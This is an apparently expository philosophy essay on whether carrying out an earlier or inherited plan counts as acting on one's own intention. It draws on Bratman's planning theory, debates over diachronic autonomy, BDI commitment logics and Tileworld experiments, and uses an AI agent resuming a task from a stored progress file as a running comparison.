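# Endorsement of stored or inherited plans as an agent's own intentions

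## What it is to act on a plan made earlier

People spend much of the day carrying out decisions they made earlier and are no longer thinking about. Some AI systems now do something that looks similar when they work through a long task in separate runs, each continuing a plan that an earlier run left in a file. Philosophers who study intentional action ask what makes carrying out an earlier decision the person's own doing. The same question is harder to answer for the software, because much less carries over from one run to the next.

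In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe someone who looks at a restaurant's menu over breakfast and decides to have an avocado burrito for lunch. When the church bells ring at noon, she gets up from her desk, walks to the restaurant and orders the burrito. She doesn't weigh it against other options, because she already chose at breakfast.

Suppose a company has an AI agent working on its website. The agent starts a new session, opens a progress file, sees that the login page is finished and a password-reset form is next, and begins writing the form. It doesn't check whether the form is the right thing to build next. *Memory tool*, a page of developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes roughly this arrangement. One advantage Anthropic gives is that a new session doesn't have to retrace earlier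 decisions.

Such an agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's context is everything it reads when it produces its next output: the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the model's own earlier output, and the contents of any file it has opened. The model cannot open a file by itself, so it writes a request for one of its tools, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. One continuous run of this kind is a session. The context is lost when the session ends, and the next session has only what earlier ones stored outside it. Anthropic's engineers regard this blank start as the main difficulty in building agents for long tasks, according to a company blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. The same trained model ordinarily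 runs in both sessions, but it also serves many other tasks and contains no plan for this website.

Neither the diner nor the website agent deliberates afresh, which raises the question of whether the plan is the agent's own intention at the moment of acting. Nefsky and Tenenbaum set out a worry about the diner, which they go on to reject. If she simply abides by the morning's decision, her earlier self seems to be in charge and she looks like an automaton. If she acts only on her judgement at noon, there was no point in deciding at breakfast, since the whole matter will be open again then.

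### Intention, desire and prediction

An intention is a commitment to act that settles what to do and guides further planning. Even a very strong desire does neither. A person can want to go to the cinema tonight and also want to finish her tax return tonight, knowing she can't do both, without being confused. Once she intends to do the tax return, she treats the question as settled and starts thinking about where the receipts are and whether there is time to eat first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits this view to the philosopher Michael Bratman, on whose planning theory intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration and serve as starting points for reasoning about means.

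Prediction is harder to separate from intention. Someone with hay fever can predict that he will sneeze in May without intending to. Someone who sets an alarm for six intends to get up then and normally expects to, but philosophers disagree over whether the expectation is part of the intention. Paul Grice observed that it sounds odd to say you intend to do something but might not do it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that intending to do something entails believing that you will. For stored plans, it is safer to keep prediction and intention separate. A person can find an old to-do list in her own handwriting and predict from experience that she will end up doing most of it, even though she hasn't yet decided to do any of it.

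A prior intention is one that someone forms before the time of action. A reviewer, for example, may intend to write about a book that she has yet to open. Many prior intentions come out of deliberation, which is weighing up options in order to settle what to do, as when a couple compares two flats on rent and noise. Nefsky and Tenenbaum call an intention with that origin a future-directed decision. Other prior intentions arise without deliberation. A commuter may intend to catch the usual train without ever having compared it with the bus. To reconsider is to reopen a question that a prior intention had settled.

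### Three possible answers

Perhaps the plan is already the diner's own intention, because the intention she formed at breakfast has persisted. Nefsky and Tenenbaum hold this view. In another of their examples, a writer decides to phone her grandmother when she finishes a paragraph. She finishes it, closes the computer and dials. She neither makes nor needs a second decision, since the same person has kept the same intention. She doesn't have to think about the intention in the meantime, as long as she keeps it as a disposition, so that the end of the paragraph (or, for the diner, the noon bells) prompts her to act. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, adds that the intention changes a little. An intention to eat there at noon has to become, at noon, an intention to eat there now, and he treats the later intention as an updated version of the earlier one.

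The endorsement answer instead emphasizes the agent's present attitude to the plan. A hiker finds a route that a stranger pencilled on the map in a mountain hut, likes it, and walks it. She had never seen the route before, so no earlier intention of hers has persisted, yet by the afternoon it is her plan. Much of this line of thought goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that freedom of action involves acting on a desire with which the agent identifies. A smoker who wishes he had no craving for a cigarette does not identify with that craving, even as he lights up.

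An account of endorsement needs to explain what in a person does the endorsing. Bratman appeals to her practical standpoint, the cares, values and policies from which she decides. When a vegetarian passes over the sausages at a buffet because of her policy about meat, she is governing herself, because attitudes that represent where she stands are guiding what she does. If she goes without because a waiter has just taken the tray away, she eats the same meal but is not governing herself. The same distinction applies to plans carried out over time. Ulysses tied himself to the mast before the sirens sang, and his plan worked. Bratman counts this only as self-management, because the ropes rather than Ulysses's own standpoint kept him on course during the singing.

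Some accounts of endorsement require the agent to actively adopt the plan, while others require only that the agent has not rejected it. On the weaker requirement, the diner endorses her plan for lunch just by walking there without misgivings. The website agent would then seem to endorse its plan too, unless endorsement also requires a standpoint that the agent lacks.

An agent may also take a plan into account as advice, evidence or an instruction, without it being her own intention. A friend's recommendation of a dentist is advice, a half-packed suitcase is evidence that its owner meant to travel, and a shift rota is an instruction. Any of these can lead someone to act, but she then acts on a new intention of her own, which she bases on something outside her.

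Nefsky and Tenenbaum think this account is wrong about the lunch case, but they also give the clearest case where it is right. Someone walking in the park sees a group practising Tai Chi and decides to sign up for classes. At that moment a stray baseball knocks him unconscious. He wakes with no intention to sign up and no memory of having decided to. Later he remembers making the decision, but not why he made it, and he signs up on the basis of that memory alone, treating his earlier self much as he would treat an expert.

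Hedden gives a more general argument for a similar conclusion in *Time-Slice Rationality*, which denies that one's earlier self has any special standing. What a person ought to believe today does not depend directly on what she believed yesterday, and she should weigh what she knows of her past opinions just as she weighs what she knows of other people's. The paper covers only belief, but Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* defends the same view of rationality in general. The view does not quite reduce the diner's plan to advice, because Hedden allows the past to matter through its effects on a person's present state of mind, which includes any intention that has persisted. It has stronger implications when no intention has persisted and the agent has only a record to go on.

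The website agent seems closer to the man in the park than to the diner, since it has a record but no recollection. The comparison is loose, though, because the progress file may well contain the reasons for each step, which the man had lost, and because the agent is instructed to read the file. When a developer switches on the memory tool, Anthropic's software automatically adds an instruction to look through the stored files before doing anything else. Whether the agent also follows the plan in response to an instruction may be a separate question.

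### Persistence, authority, endorsement, authorship

People can easily argue past each other about these cases, because asking whether a plan is "really the agent's own" can mean asking any of four things:

- Has the agent kept the intention, in mind or as a disposition, up to the time of action? (persistence)
- Does the earlier decision give the agent a reason to act on it now, or put her under some requirement to? (authority)
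- Does the agent now stand behind the plan? (endorsement)
- Who formed the plan? (authorship)

An intention can persist without having authority, because persistence is a matter of psychology and authority concerns what one ought to do. Bratman imagines a student who plans to take a law degree with a focus on criminal law, and who then comes to believe, sensibly, that there is conclusive reason to switch to tort law. If the old intention remains, it lacks authority, and acting on it would be stubborn. A decision may also keep its authority after the intention is gone. The man in the park no longer intends to take up Tai Chi, but if he has grounds to trust the judgement he made there, the decision may still bear on what he ought to do.

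Ferrero (2010) writes in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* that a past decision guides an agent and does not goad her. It does not mechanically trigger her walking at noon. Nor does it work like a precommitment, such as handing one's car keys to a friend before a party, which works by changing the options. Philosophers disagree about where the authority of a past decision comes from, and about whether the diner needs it at all, since she may simply be acting on an intention she still has.

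Nothing an agent does later can change who made a plan. The hiker endorses a route that she did not draw up. An agent can also fail to endorse a plan he made himself, and Bratman has a case that comes close to this. A person resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, and at the party comes to think that several would be better. He made the resolution, but it is unclear whether the resolution or his evaluation at the party represents where he stands. Bratman treats this as a real difficulty.

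Two more terms are useful in discussing AI agents. A recorded plan is one that is written down or otherwise stored externally, whether or not any intention has persisted alongside it. A shopping list is a recorded plan even if the shopper remembers every item. An inherited plan is one that the acting agent finds already in place, whether an earlier session, another agent or a person left it there. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that lets developers tell which agent and session a stored memory came from, which is useful when several agents can write to the same store. Developers could use such a log to find out who put the password-reset form on the list, but not whether the agent now building the form endorses it.

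### Why the answer matters

Nefsky and Tenenbaum hold that autonomy requires, at a minimum, that a person act on her own intention, or at least on her own reasons or desires. If the diner's plan is not hers at noon, she fails that test, and so does everyone else for a good part of every day. That would be surprising, which is some evidence that a theory with this consequence is mistaken somewhere. It is much less clear that it would be surprising if the website agent failed the test.

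Whether an action is intentional also matters for responsibility. Moral evaluation of actions deals mainly with intentional ones, according to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, although people also blame a drunk driver for a crash he never intended. Merely carrying out a plan from elsewhere doesn't necessarily excuse someone, as a well-known example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests. A man paid to pump water into a house's cistern discovers that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping. He poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he has no wish to harm them and is only doing the job. Software may or may not be able to bear responsibility at all. If it can't, the blame for a bad step falls on people, perhaps whoever wrote the step into the file or whoever set the agent to follow the file without checking it.

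In practice, whether a plan is the agent's own intention matters most for deciding when to reopen it. Reopening every plan means losing the benefits of deciding ahead, such as having an answer ready when there is no time to think and being someone others can coordinate with. But a person who never reopens plans runs a risk, because settled intentions in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, may leave her insensitive to moral reasons that have changed in the meantime. If the website plan is the agent's own intention, the natural default is to get on with the form, but if it is advice or evidence, the agent should first consider how good it is and whether it is out of date.

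Those defaults are rough, because whose plan it is does not settle how firmly to hold to it. A surgeon's advice can deserve more deference than a decision one made oneself at two in the morning. The harm a mistake could do also matters. An agent can build a password-reset form without rechecking the plan, but if the next item on the list were to delete the customer database, it should check first, whoever made the plan.

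## How an intention lasts without being reconsidered

The diner who decided at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch doesn't reconsider at noon, and most people wouldn't find that odd. Bratman's planning theory explains why this is usually reasonable, starting from the facts that people have limited time to think and many activities to coordinate.

### Why people settle things in advance

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons why people plan ahead instead of making each decision when it arises. Deliberation takes time, and there is often too little of it at the moment of action, so it helps to have deliberated earlier. People also need to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own later actions.

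Most plans leave many details open. Bratman's example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which he formed without deciding how to get from his hotel to the airport. Because he intends to catch the flight, he now has to decide how to get there, and only options that would get him there are worth considering. An afternoon limousine would, but he also plans to see an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing prices. That leaves a cab or a bus after the visit, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

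A plan shapes an agent's deliberation before she weighs any pros and cons because, on Bratman's account, it has to meet two demands. Her plans must be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, and she must work out the means soon enough to carry them out. A traveller who hasn't arranged a way to the airport by Sunday evening fails the second demand, even if nothing she intends conflicts with anything else.

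A plan to fly on Sunday would not help a traveler much if he kept asking himself whether to fly at all. Each time, he would also have to reconsider the visit to his friend, the cab, and the arrangement for his wife to meet him. An intention therefore needs some resistance to reconsideration. Bratman calls this stability and treats it as part of what it is to have an intention.

Stability comes in degrees. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes a passage from Bratman's 1987 book in which one planner reconsiders whenever things differ slightly from what he expected, and another only after something like an earthquake. Makowski also separates stability from inertia, the bare psychological tendency of an intention to survive until the time of action. An intention can have plenty of inertia when the agent ought to have dropped it long ago, whereas reasonable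 stability includes being ready to reconsider when there is good cause.

### When new information should reopen a plan

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement about what is best given what one believes so far. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, there is generally no reason to keep acting on the report. Bratman thinks this comparison is misleading because it leaves out the time and effort that reconsidering takes.

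Some new beliefs require an agent to reconsider. If Bratman learns that there are no flights on Sunday, he has to rethink his plan, since he can't rationally intend to do something he believes he cannot do. If he only learns of one more reason to go home, he doesn't need to reconsider. The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and when he arrives he finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them. Or suppose he learns on the way that a string quartet is also playing tonight. In either case he has some reason to reconsider, but it doesn't follow that he should.

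If he did reconsider, he might still choose the theatre, or he might prefer the quartet by too small a margin to justify the trouble. Reconsidering takes time, and other plans usually depend on the original one by then. Perhaps he has booked a table near the theatre and told a friend where to find him at the interval. Makowski adds a "snowball effect" from Bratman's later work, in which acting on an intention changes the world in ways that often make it more sensible to continue, as when someone has already crossed town. On Bratman's view, reconsidering is worthwhile only when the agent would change his mind and the gain from changing would outweigh the time and trouble of reconsidering.

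So he can reasonably walk into the theatre even though he would reasonably have chosen the quartet if he had been deciding from scratch on the pavement. Davidson's comparison does not allow for this result.

He usually can't tell which kind of case he is in without doing the thinking he hoped to avoid, so something other than a fresh calculation has to determine whether he thinks again. One possibility is deliberate nonreconsideration, as when a couple halfway through renovating their kitchen discuss whether to reopen the question of the layout and decide that it is too late. Another is a policy. An investor may review her pension every January and ignore market news for the rest of the year. The diner has done neither. She gets up when the bells ring because she is in the habit of doing what she has decided to do, unless something strikes her as wrong.

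Bratman thinks it is occasionally appropriate to deliberate about whether to reconsider an intention, but that anyone who did this regularly would get hopelessly tangled up. In his 1992 paper, he uses the label "habits of reconsideration" for policies, habits, and whatever makes a problem catch someone's attention. These work alike for his purposes because the agent doesn't deliberate on the particular occasion about whether to reconsider.

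### Judging the habit instead of the case

If habits mostly determine whether an agent reconsiders a plan, it is natural to assess those habits. On Bratman's two-tier test, a habit of reconsideration is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on satisfying the agent's rational desires is good enough. Not reconsidering a plan on a particular occasion is then reasonable if it came from a reasonable habit. If forming the intention was also reasonable, it is reasonable to have it now and to act on it.

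As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that reviewing a plan loses the agent 1 unit, acting on an obsolete plan loses 6, and a review always catches an obsolete plan in time. If *p* is the chance that the plan is obsolete, going ahead without a review has an expected loss of 6*p*, while reviewing always loses 1. Reviewing is therefore better when *p* exceeds 1/6.

Suppose the agent has sixty such plans and six are obsolete, so each plan has a 1/10 chance of being obsolete. Reviewing all of them loses 60 and reviewing none loses 36, so the habit of carrying on is better, even though it produces six bad results.

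An agent can do better still with a habit of reviewing plans only when she sees warning signs. Suppose something looks slightly off in ten of the sixty cases, and five of those ten plans are obsolete. An agent who reviews only those ten loses 10 to the reviews and 6 to the one obsolete plan that gave no warning, 16 in total. The chance that a plan is obsolete is 1/2 with a warning sign, far above the threshold, and 1/50 without one, far below it. She doesn't need to calculate these probabilities if she tends to notice when something looks off.

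The calculation leaves out several factors. If a review catches only half of the obsolete plans, the threshold doubles to 1/3, and a tired reviewer may also throw out good plans. The loss also varies, since some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. A plan's chance of being obsolete tends to grow with age, and an agent who finds a plan obsolete needs more time to come up with another.

Most importantly for Bratman, the sum leaves out other people. If you and I are to meet for lunch, I will go further out of my way to be there if I know you don't reopen such arrangements lightly. Your reluctance to reconsider makes you a better partner as well as saving you thinking time. Similarly, a person starting a book makes early sacrifices for it, and she can justify them more easily if she knows she won't treat every setback as an excuse to reconsider the project. Bratman counts these benefits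 when he assesses a habit, so his test favours somewhat firmer habits than the effort saved on thinking would support on its own.

### The worry about rule-worship

Tests of this kind have a well-known weakness. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart pointed it out in rule utilitarianism, the view that we should judge rules by their consequences and acts by whether they fit the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has the best consequences overall, but breaking one promise, made to a dying man on a desert island, would clearly do more good. Someone who accepts the rule only for its consequences, and can see that following it here makes things worse, seems to have no reason to follow it, and Smart called following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship".

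Bratman's planner could end up in the same position. She has a good habit of not reconsidering her plans, but today she can plainly see that she would do better to abandon one, even allowing for the effort of rethinking it. Should she carry on with the plan because the habit is good?

He says that an agent must reconsider if it is obvious to her that doing so would be worth it and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement. He admits that he can't guarantee that every reasonable habit has a built-in exception for such cases, since a habit without the exception might sometimes have better consequences. He therefore restricts the test to occasions on which the habit determines whether she reconsiders, which excludes these obvious cases.

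That proviso about distrust is important. The man who resolved to have a single drink at the party may find it obvious by ten o'clock that several would be better. He has good reason to distrust his judgement then, but he may be in no condition to notice it. Bratman's restriction works well for the traveller whose flight no longer suits her, but it gives much less guidance when the agent herself has changed.

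Edward McClennen also thinks that plans should constrain later choices, but he would drop the restriction. He and Bratman disagree about a puzzle that Gregory Kavka invented. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill but won't kill you. In McClennen's version, a machine also checks whether you are capable of going through with it. You get the money in the morning, before you have to drink. McClennen argues that you should adopt a policy of sticking to such plans, because it would make you rich, and then drink the toxin. Bratman replies that you shouldn't drink it, because by the afternoon it will be obvious that drinking gains you nothing. On Bratman's view, a rational person who foresees this can't form the intention and so doesn't get the money.

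Bratman conjectures that things may be different for someone designing a machine. The designer can choose whichever general strategy of reconsideration works best over the long run and build it in, with or without an exception for obvious cases. This isn't rule-worship, because the designer reasons only about the strategy and never faces the particular choice. This seems right for a simple planning program. It is less clear how it applies to an agent like the one building the website, since a language model can write out an argument for abandoning a plan while carrying it out.

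### Commitment in formal logic

Computer scientists took up the planning theory early because they had the same problem. A robot that never replans will keep pushing at a locked door, but if it replans continuously it will never get anything done. Many of them built belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that represent their beliefs, desires and commitments separately. To specify such a program, they had to say exactly when it may give up a commitment.

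Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), proposed one of the first precise answers, the persistent goal. In symbols, and writing *x* for the agent and *p* for the condition the agent wants to bring about:

P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) ≡ GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) )

BEL stands for belief and GOAL for what the agent has chosen to pursue. LATER *p* means that *p* is false now and will be true later, □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true, and BEFORE(*q*, *r*) means that if *r* ever comes true, *q* comes true first. So the agent has chosen to pursue *p* and believes that it is not yet true. Before she gives up the goal, she must come to believe either that *p* is true or that it never will be.

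Roughly, an agent intends to do something when she has a persistent goal of having done it, having believed just beforehand that she was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes things she does by accident.

The definition has some odd consequences. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) describes several that Singh had found. One is that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal hasn't yet been achieved, and a lumberjack who has just swung his axe can't believe that he hasn't. Creel and colleagues repair this by tying each action to an expected result. The lumberjack's second stroke is intentional because he means it to cut deeper than the first.

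Another objection is that a persistent goal is too hard to give up. An agent with such a goal must keep it even if it becomes burdensome or she no longer cares about it. Cohen and Levesque called this kind of commitment fanatical and also defined a relativized version, which the agent may drop when she comes to believe that a specified condition holds.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, turned this into a choice among strategies. Their logic represents the future as a branching tree. Something is inevitable if it holds on every branch and optional if it holds on at least one, and ◇*p* means that *p* is true sooner or later. Blind commitment then looks like this:

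INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) U BEL(*p*) )

U stands for "until". An agent who intends that *p* will inevitably come about keeps that intention on every branch until she believes *p*. The other strategies differ only in what comes after the U.

| Commitment | After the U | The agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(*p*) | she believes she has achieved it |
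| Single-minded | BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇*p*) | she believes she has achieved it, or no longer believes it possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇*p*) | she believes she has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal |

A courier intends to deliver a parcel across a river, but the only bridge collapses. If she is blindly committed, she still intends to deliver it, while a single-minded courier gives up once she believes she can't get across. If the bridge is fine but the customer calls to cancel the order, the single-minded courier delivers the parcel anyway, since delivery is still possible. An open-minded courier goes home if the call also led her to drop the goal.

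Agents can mix these kinds of commitment. Rao and Georgeff were particularly interested in an agent who is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, so she is free to change her goals but doesn't keep reconsidering how to reach them. They also prove that a blindly committed agent who never puts her intentions off forever will eventually believe she has succeeded. The proof guarantees actual success only if she is also never wrong about whether she has succeeded.

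These formulas specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not when she should reconsider it, which was Bratman's question. A perfectly single-minded courier could follow them and still spend the whole day checking whether the bridge was standing. Rao and Georgeff present their strategies as groundwork for an analysis of reconsideration. Logic alone can't determine how often to check, because that depends on how much time and effort checking takes and how quickly the world changes.

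### Bold and cautious agents

Those things can be measured, at least in a toy world. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by moving tiles into holes while the world changes around it. They expected that the best strategy for deciding when to think would depend largely on the environment.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents with different degrees of commitment in a simplified Tileworld, varying how fast the world changed. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, and a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents scored higher when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time rechecking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to score higher, because they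 noticed sooner when a hole they were heading for had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a more demanding version, where agents also had to manage fuel and could score extra by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Her most committed agent seldom weighed new options until it had finished its plan, while her least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it perceived. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination.

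The most committed agent did significantly better than the least committed one at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. At the slowest rate, scores varied too much from trial to trial to show a difference, partly because an agent sometimes had time to complete every task. At the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything.

In between, the advantage of commitment rose with the rate of change, peaked and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects of a faster world. The agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so saving on thought is more valuable. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so passing up a good opportunity does more harm. The threshold of 1/6 in the earlier illustration doesn't reflect this, because the illustration holds the effort of a review fixed while the chance of obsolescence rises.

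Pollack describes her results as replicating and extending those of Kinny and Georgeff. In both studies, commitment could benefit an agent overall even though it sometimes led to worse choices. The results differ for worlds that change very fast, where Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents tended to do better but commitment never became a disadvantage for Pollack's agents. However, the studies tested slightly different things. Pollack's strategy, called filtering, screens out options that conflict with current plans unless they seem important enough, and this exception may have protected her committed agents from the worst effects of sticking to a plan.

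The general lesson of both studies is that no level of boldness is right everywhere, which supports Makowski's criticism of Bratman. He argues that Bratman says too little about the planner's environment and puts too much weight on reasons for keeping plans. Makowski thinks plans in unstable surroundings also need what he calls plasticity, because people there often abandon intentions without stopping to reconsider them. The experiments also leave out the benefits of reliability that Bratman counts in favour of firmer habits, because nobody depended on the Tileworld agents to keep their plans.

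### Stability without ownership

Suppose a man's father decided that his son would take over the family shop, and the son has gone along with this since he was a boy. The plan now meets all of Bratman's conditions for an intention. It settles what he will do, leads him to learn bookkeeping, and rules out a job abroad. He never reconsiders it, and since the shop does well, this may even benefit him. He has the intention in the sense that it persists, but someone could still reasonably doubt that he endorses it, because he may simply never have felt able to question it.

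In formal belief-desire-intention models, a programmer can write an intention directly into an agent and give the agent a strategy of blind commitment. The agent then holds on to the plan more firmly than a person would, but this shows only that the programmer chose that strategy.

Bratman came to think that the practical benefits of planning do not fully explain why its norms have force in a particular case. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he argues that these pragmatic reasons need a supplement, and he looks for it in the agent's self-governance. Self-governance depends on whether the plan fits with where the agent stands, which we can't tell from how rarely she reconsiders it.

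It is unclear whether the website agent's intention persists into the new session, where there may be only a file and no prior intention to reconsider. The agent carries on with the plan without reconsidering it, as an agent with a stable intention would. But an agent that obeys an instruction to follow the file, or one that tends to continue whatever text it finds, would behave in the same way.

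## Why an earlier decision should count now

A habit of keeping to plans may serve the diner well over the years, but at noon she is deciding only about today's lunch. If her choice of the burrito at breakfast has no bearing on what she should do now, it is hard to see why she should consider it. Philosophers disagree about what bearing it has, and many came to the question through a puzzle about autonomy.

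### The problem of diachronic autonomy

The problem of diachronic autonomy, or autonomy over time, is how someone can settle in advance what she will do and still be in charge of herself when she does it. The diner discussed earlier raises this problem because she seems either to be obeying her earlier self or to have made her decision at breakfast for nothing.

People can control their later behaviour in many ways that don't look much like deciding. Nefsky and Tenenbaum imagine someone who would stay and watch a soap opera, so she hypnotises herself so that its theme song makes her go to her office, leaving her no choice. Less drastically, she might give away all the ice cream in her freezer, so that she could still choose to have some for dessert but would have to go across town to get it.

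A solution therefore has to show how a decision can be effective without being manipulative, two demands that Ferrero credits to the philosopher David Velleman. For Velleman, a decision is effective if it gets the later self to choose something she would not otherwise have chosen. By this test, the demands are hard to meet together, because the more a decision changes what the diner does at noon, the more it looks like interference.

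### A decision as a new reason

According to Nefsky and Tenenbaum, Velleman thinks a decision gives the later self a reason to carry it out. He argues that if today's decisions gave us no reasons tomorrow, either they would have no control over what we do then or we would be their passive instruments. But people plainly can decide ahead and remain in charge, so he concludes that decisions must create reasons. He knows that some people think it foolish to keep a commitment for its own sake, but he thinks the argument settles the matter whatever their intuitions.

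He only sketches what the reason might be. He thinks autonomy is the constitutive aim of action, meaning that aiming at autonomy is part of what makes something an action. On this view, considerations that bear on autonomy are reasons for acting, and he hopes decisions about the future will provide some of these reasons.

Sarah Paul's proposal is more practical. Suppose the diner thinks that the burrito place and a fajita place across the road are equally good. If she switches at noon, she loses nothing directly, but she gets some evidence that her decisions don't determine what she does. As such evidence builds up, she will find it harder to treat her decisions as authoritative, which would hurt her when she is trying to resist a temptation or cooperate with other people. So she has a reason to go where she decided to go.

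Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that this is the wrong reason. The diner chose the burrito because it would be delicious. On Paul's account, she now eats it at least partly to protect her ability to make decisions, and on Velleman's, to protect her autonomy. Velleman could reply that she acts on her original reasons, and that the new one becomes hers only if she reopens the question. Nefsky and Tenenbaum accept that this reply may remove the odd motive. But the new reason still has to explain why following through is autonomous, and they don't think it can.

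They worry that giving someone a reason can be a way of coercing her. A robber who demands your money or your life gives you an excellent reason to hand over your wallet. He works through your deliberation rather than bypassing it, but you are hardly acting freely. Some incentives are harmless, such as a good dinner for a friend who helps you move house. The reason Velleman and Paul describe is more like the robber's threat than the dinner, because it amounts to "do as I decided, or your capacities as an agent will suffer".

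A defender could point out that the robber's victim gains nothing from the arrangement, whereas at noon the diner still wants to be able to make effective decisions as much as she did at breakfast. That makes the pressure on her seem less sinister. Even so, the reason Paul describes is weak, because abandoning one lunch plan is poor evidence that someone can't keep a resolution.

Ferrero also objects that if a decision works by adding an incentive, a bad option can gain support merely because someone chose it, which Bratman calls bootstrapping. If the diner learns on the way that the restaurant's kitchen is filthy, her decision to eat there shouldn't count in favour of eating there at all. Paul concentrates on equally good options, where this problem doesn't arise, but her reason seems to apply to bad decisions too.

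### A requirement to follow through

Bratman tries to avoid bootstrapping by not giving the diner a new reason. He proposes a requirement on how her attitudes fit together over time. Requirements of this kind are familiar from belief. If *q* obviously follows from *p*, someone who believes *p* ought to believe *q* or else stop believing *p*. It doesn't follow that she ought to believe *q*, because *p* may be false and she may do better to drop it. Philosophers call such a requirement wide-scope, because the "ought" applies to the whole conditional:

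Ought( believe *p* → believe *q* )

Bratman's requirement, which he labels (D), has the same shape. Write *I* for the agent's intending at an earlier time to do X at a later time, and *G* for her being confident throughout the interval that her grounds adequately support that intention. In Nefsky and Tenenbaum's rewording, (D) is then:

Ought( (*I* ∧ *G*) → she does X at the later time )

Bratman writes that it is irrational to combine *I* and *G* with newly abandoning the intention when the time comes. He calls this irrational "locally", so the fault lies in the particular case and not just in a policy of dropping plans. The diner can avoid this irrationality by going for the burrito or by changing her assessment of the grounds for it, but not by keeping her assessment and dropping the plan.

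This is stricter than a proposal by John Broome, who also prefers requirements to reasons. Broome holds that a person must carry out a decision unless she repudiates it, which takes only a moment's deliberate thought and need not be irrational. He explains this default by people's causal tendency to keep an intention until they carry it out. Ferrero objects that, on this explanation, a person exercises rational control at the time of action only by repudiating her decision, not by carrying it out.

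(D) often adds little. If the diner can see at noon that the burrito is clearly the best choice, she ought to choose it whether or not she decided anything at breakfast. As Ferrero (2012) points out in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, (D) makes a distinctive difference when the grounds leave more than one option open.

Bratman's main example of this comes from Sartre. A young man in wartime has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he thinks neither option outweighs the other. He decides to stay. Later, without changing that view, he decides to go. Bratman calls this shuffling. The young man governs himself at each time, because he acts on something he values. But Bratman thinks he governs himself less well over the whole period than if he had stuck to his first choice. The shortfall is a matter of degree, because some broader plan, such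 as giving due weight to loyalty, may have survived the switch.

The first of Nefsky and Tenenbaum's two objections is that a requirement can be as manipulative as a threat. Suppose you refuse to do my laundry because you are busy cleaning your whole house. I scatter my dirty clothes on your floor and block the doors and windows. Since you won't count the house as clean with dirty clothes in it, rationality now requires you to wash them or give up your project. I have exploited a legitimate requirement to control you. So if the diner's breakfast decision looked like an attempt to control her, calling the pressure a requirement doesn't remove that worry. This does little damage to Bratman, though, because he doesn't offer (D) as a solution to the puzzle, as they acknowledge. He argues for it from his account of self-governance.

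Their second objection is to that account. A customer thinks a red shirt and a blue one are equally good. She asks for the red, then the blue, then the red again, and finally the blue. She is indecisive, but her point of view stays the same throughout. Nefsky and Tenenbaum don't see why it should matter if she has lunch between two of the changes.

Ferrero reaches a similar verdict and calls (D) a form of practical conservatism. Someone who has begun to act on a plan has often made it the better option, which gives her an ordinary reason to continue. If the options are still equal, only what she has already put into the old plan favours it, and sticking to it for that reason is the sunk-cost fallacy. Ferrero accepts that a person who constantly shuffles will waste a great deal of effort. That supports a general policy against shuffling but doesn't make each switch irrational.

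Bratman concedes part of this. He had argued that the function of plans is to settle questions and so tie a person's conduct together over time. He now grants that a critic could limit that function to cases where the agent still thinks her reasons strongly favour the plan. His new argument compares one person's planning with people acting together. Someone who expects to be short of time at an evening interview decides that afternoon how to handle certain questions. In the afternoon she intends to carry out the strategy through the intention she will have that evening, and in the evening she intends to follow through on what she planned. The details she works out at each time have to fit together. Two people who share a project have intentions that interlock in much the same way.

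The comparison has limits, as Bratman says, because the evening can't influence the afternoon. For the same reason, he rejects Edward McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between earlier and later selves, since the earlier self won't be there to respond if the later one defaults. A closer parallel is a cathedral built over several generations, where later masons respond to earlier ones but not the other way round.

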